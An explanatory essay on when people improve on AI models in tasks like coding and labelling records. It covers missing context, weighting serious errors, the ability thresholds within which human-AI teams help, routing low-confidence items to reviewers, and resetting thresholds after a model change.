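In psychologist Paul Meehl's classic example, a formula may predict very well whether someone will go to the cinema tonight, but anyone who knows that the person has just broken a leg should overrule it. A hospital coder who has phoned a doctor to clarify an ambiguous note also has information the model lacks, as does a radiologist who has examined the patient. In Agarwal and colleagues' experiment, radiologists were more accurate when given the patient's history but not, on average, when given the model's predictions.

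This advantage lasts only while the model lacks the information. Image models such as the one in that experiment take only the scan as input, but a language model can also be given the patient's notes. Before paying people to supply missing context, an organisation should check whether it could give that context to the model. If it can't, people need to know which information the model had, or they may overrule the model because of a fact it has already accounted for.

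People can also be worth including if they prevent rare but serious errors. Suppose a model working alone makes 50 errors in 1,000 records, five of them serious, while people with suggestions make 60, one of them serious. The model is more accurate, but if a serious error does as much harm as 20 ordinary ones, the model's errors are equivalent to 45 + 5 × 20 = 145 ordinary errors, and those of the assisted people to 59 + 20 = 79. Vaccaro and colleagues recommend measures that weigh errors in this way. Including people for this reason requires evidence that they do catch the serious errors, which a study of average accuracy can't provide.

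### What better models change

Better models help people more, but are harder for people to improve on. *A Bayesian Framework for Human-AI Collaboration* (2026) uses a mathematical model to identify two thresholds of AI ability. Above the first, the AI is good enough to help people despite their mistakes in using it. Above the second, it is better to use the AI alone. A person and an AI together can outperform either alone only between these thresholds, and this range shrinks as the AI's information overlaps more with the person's. When the overlap is small, even a weak AI can help.

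Choosing whose answer to use also gets harder. Suppose a model is right on 95% of items, and the tenth of items it is least confident about contains half of its errors. It is then unsure and wrong on 2.5% of all items, and unsure but right on 7.5%. If people correctly label 40% of the unsure items the model gets wrong and 85% of those it gets right, sending them the whole tenth corrects errors on 1.0% of all items and introduces errors on 1.1%. Overall accuracy falls slightly, even though the model's confidence is a good guide to its errors.

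The studies by Xu and colleagues and by Shi and colleagues can't show how quickly people's contribution is shrinking. The share of questions that only people got right was larger in Shi and colleagues' study (12.7%) than in Xu and colleagues' (8.9%), but Shi and colleagues had excluded tasks on which models already did well. Both studies used crowd workers, and experts might correct more of a strong model's errors on specialised questions.

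A new model can make an old division of work obsolete. Its confidence scores may run higher or lower, so a threshold of 0.62 could send people far more or far fewer items than before. It may also fail on different labels from those people have learned to check. An organisation therefore needs to set the threshold and divide the labels again after each change of model.
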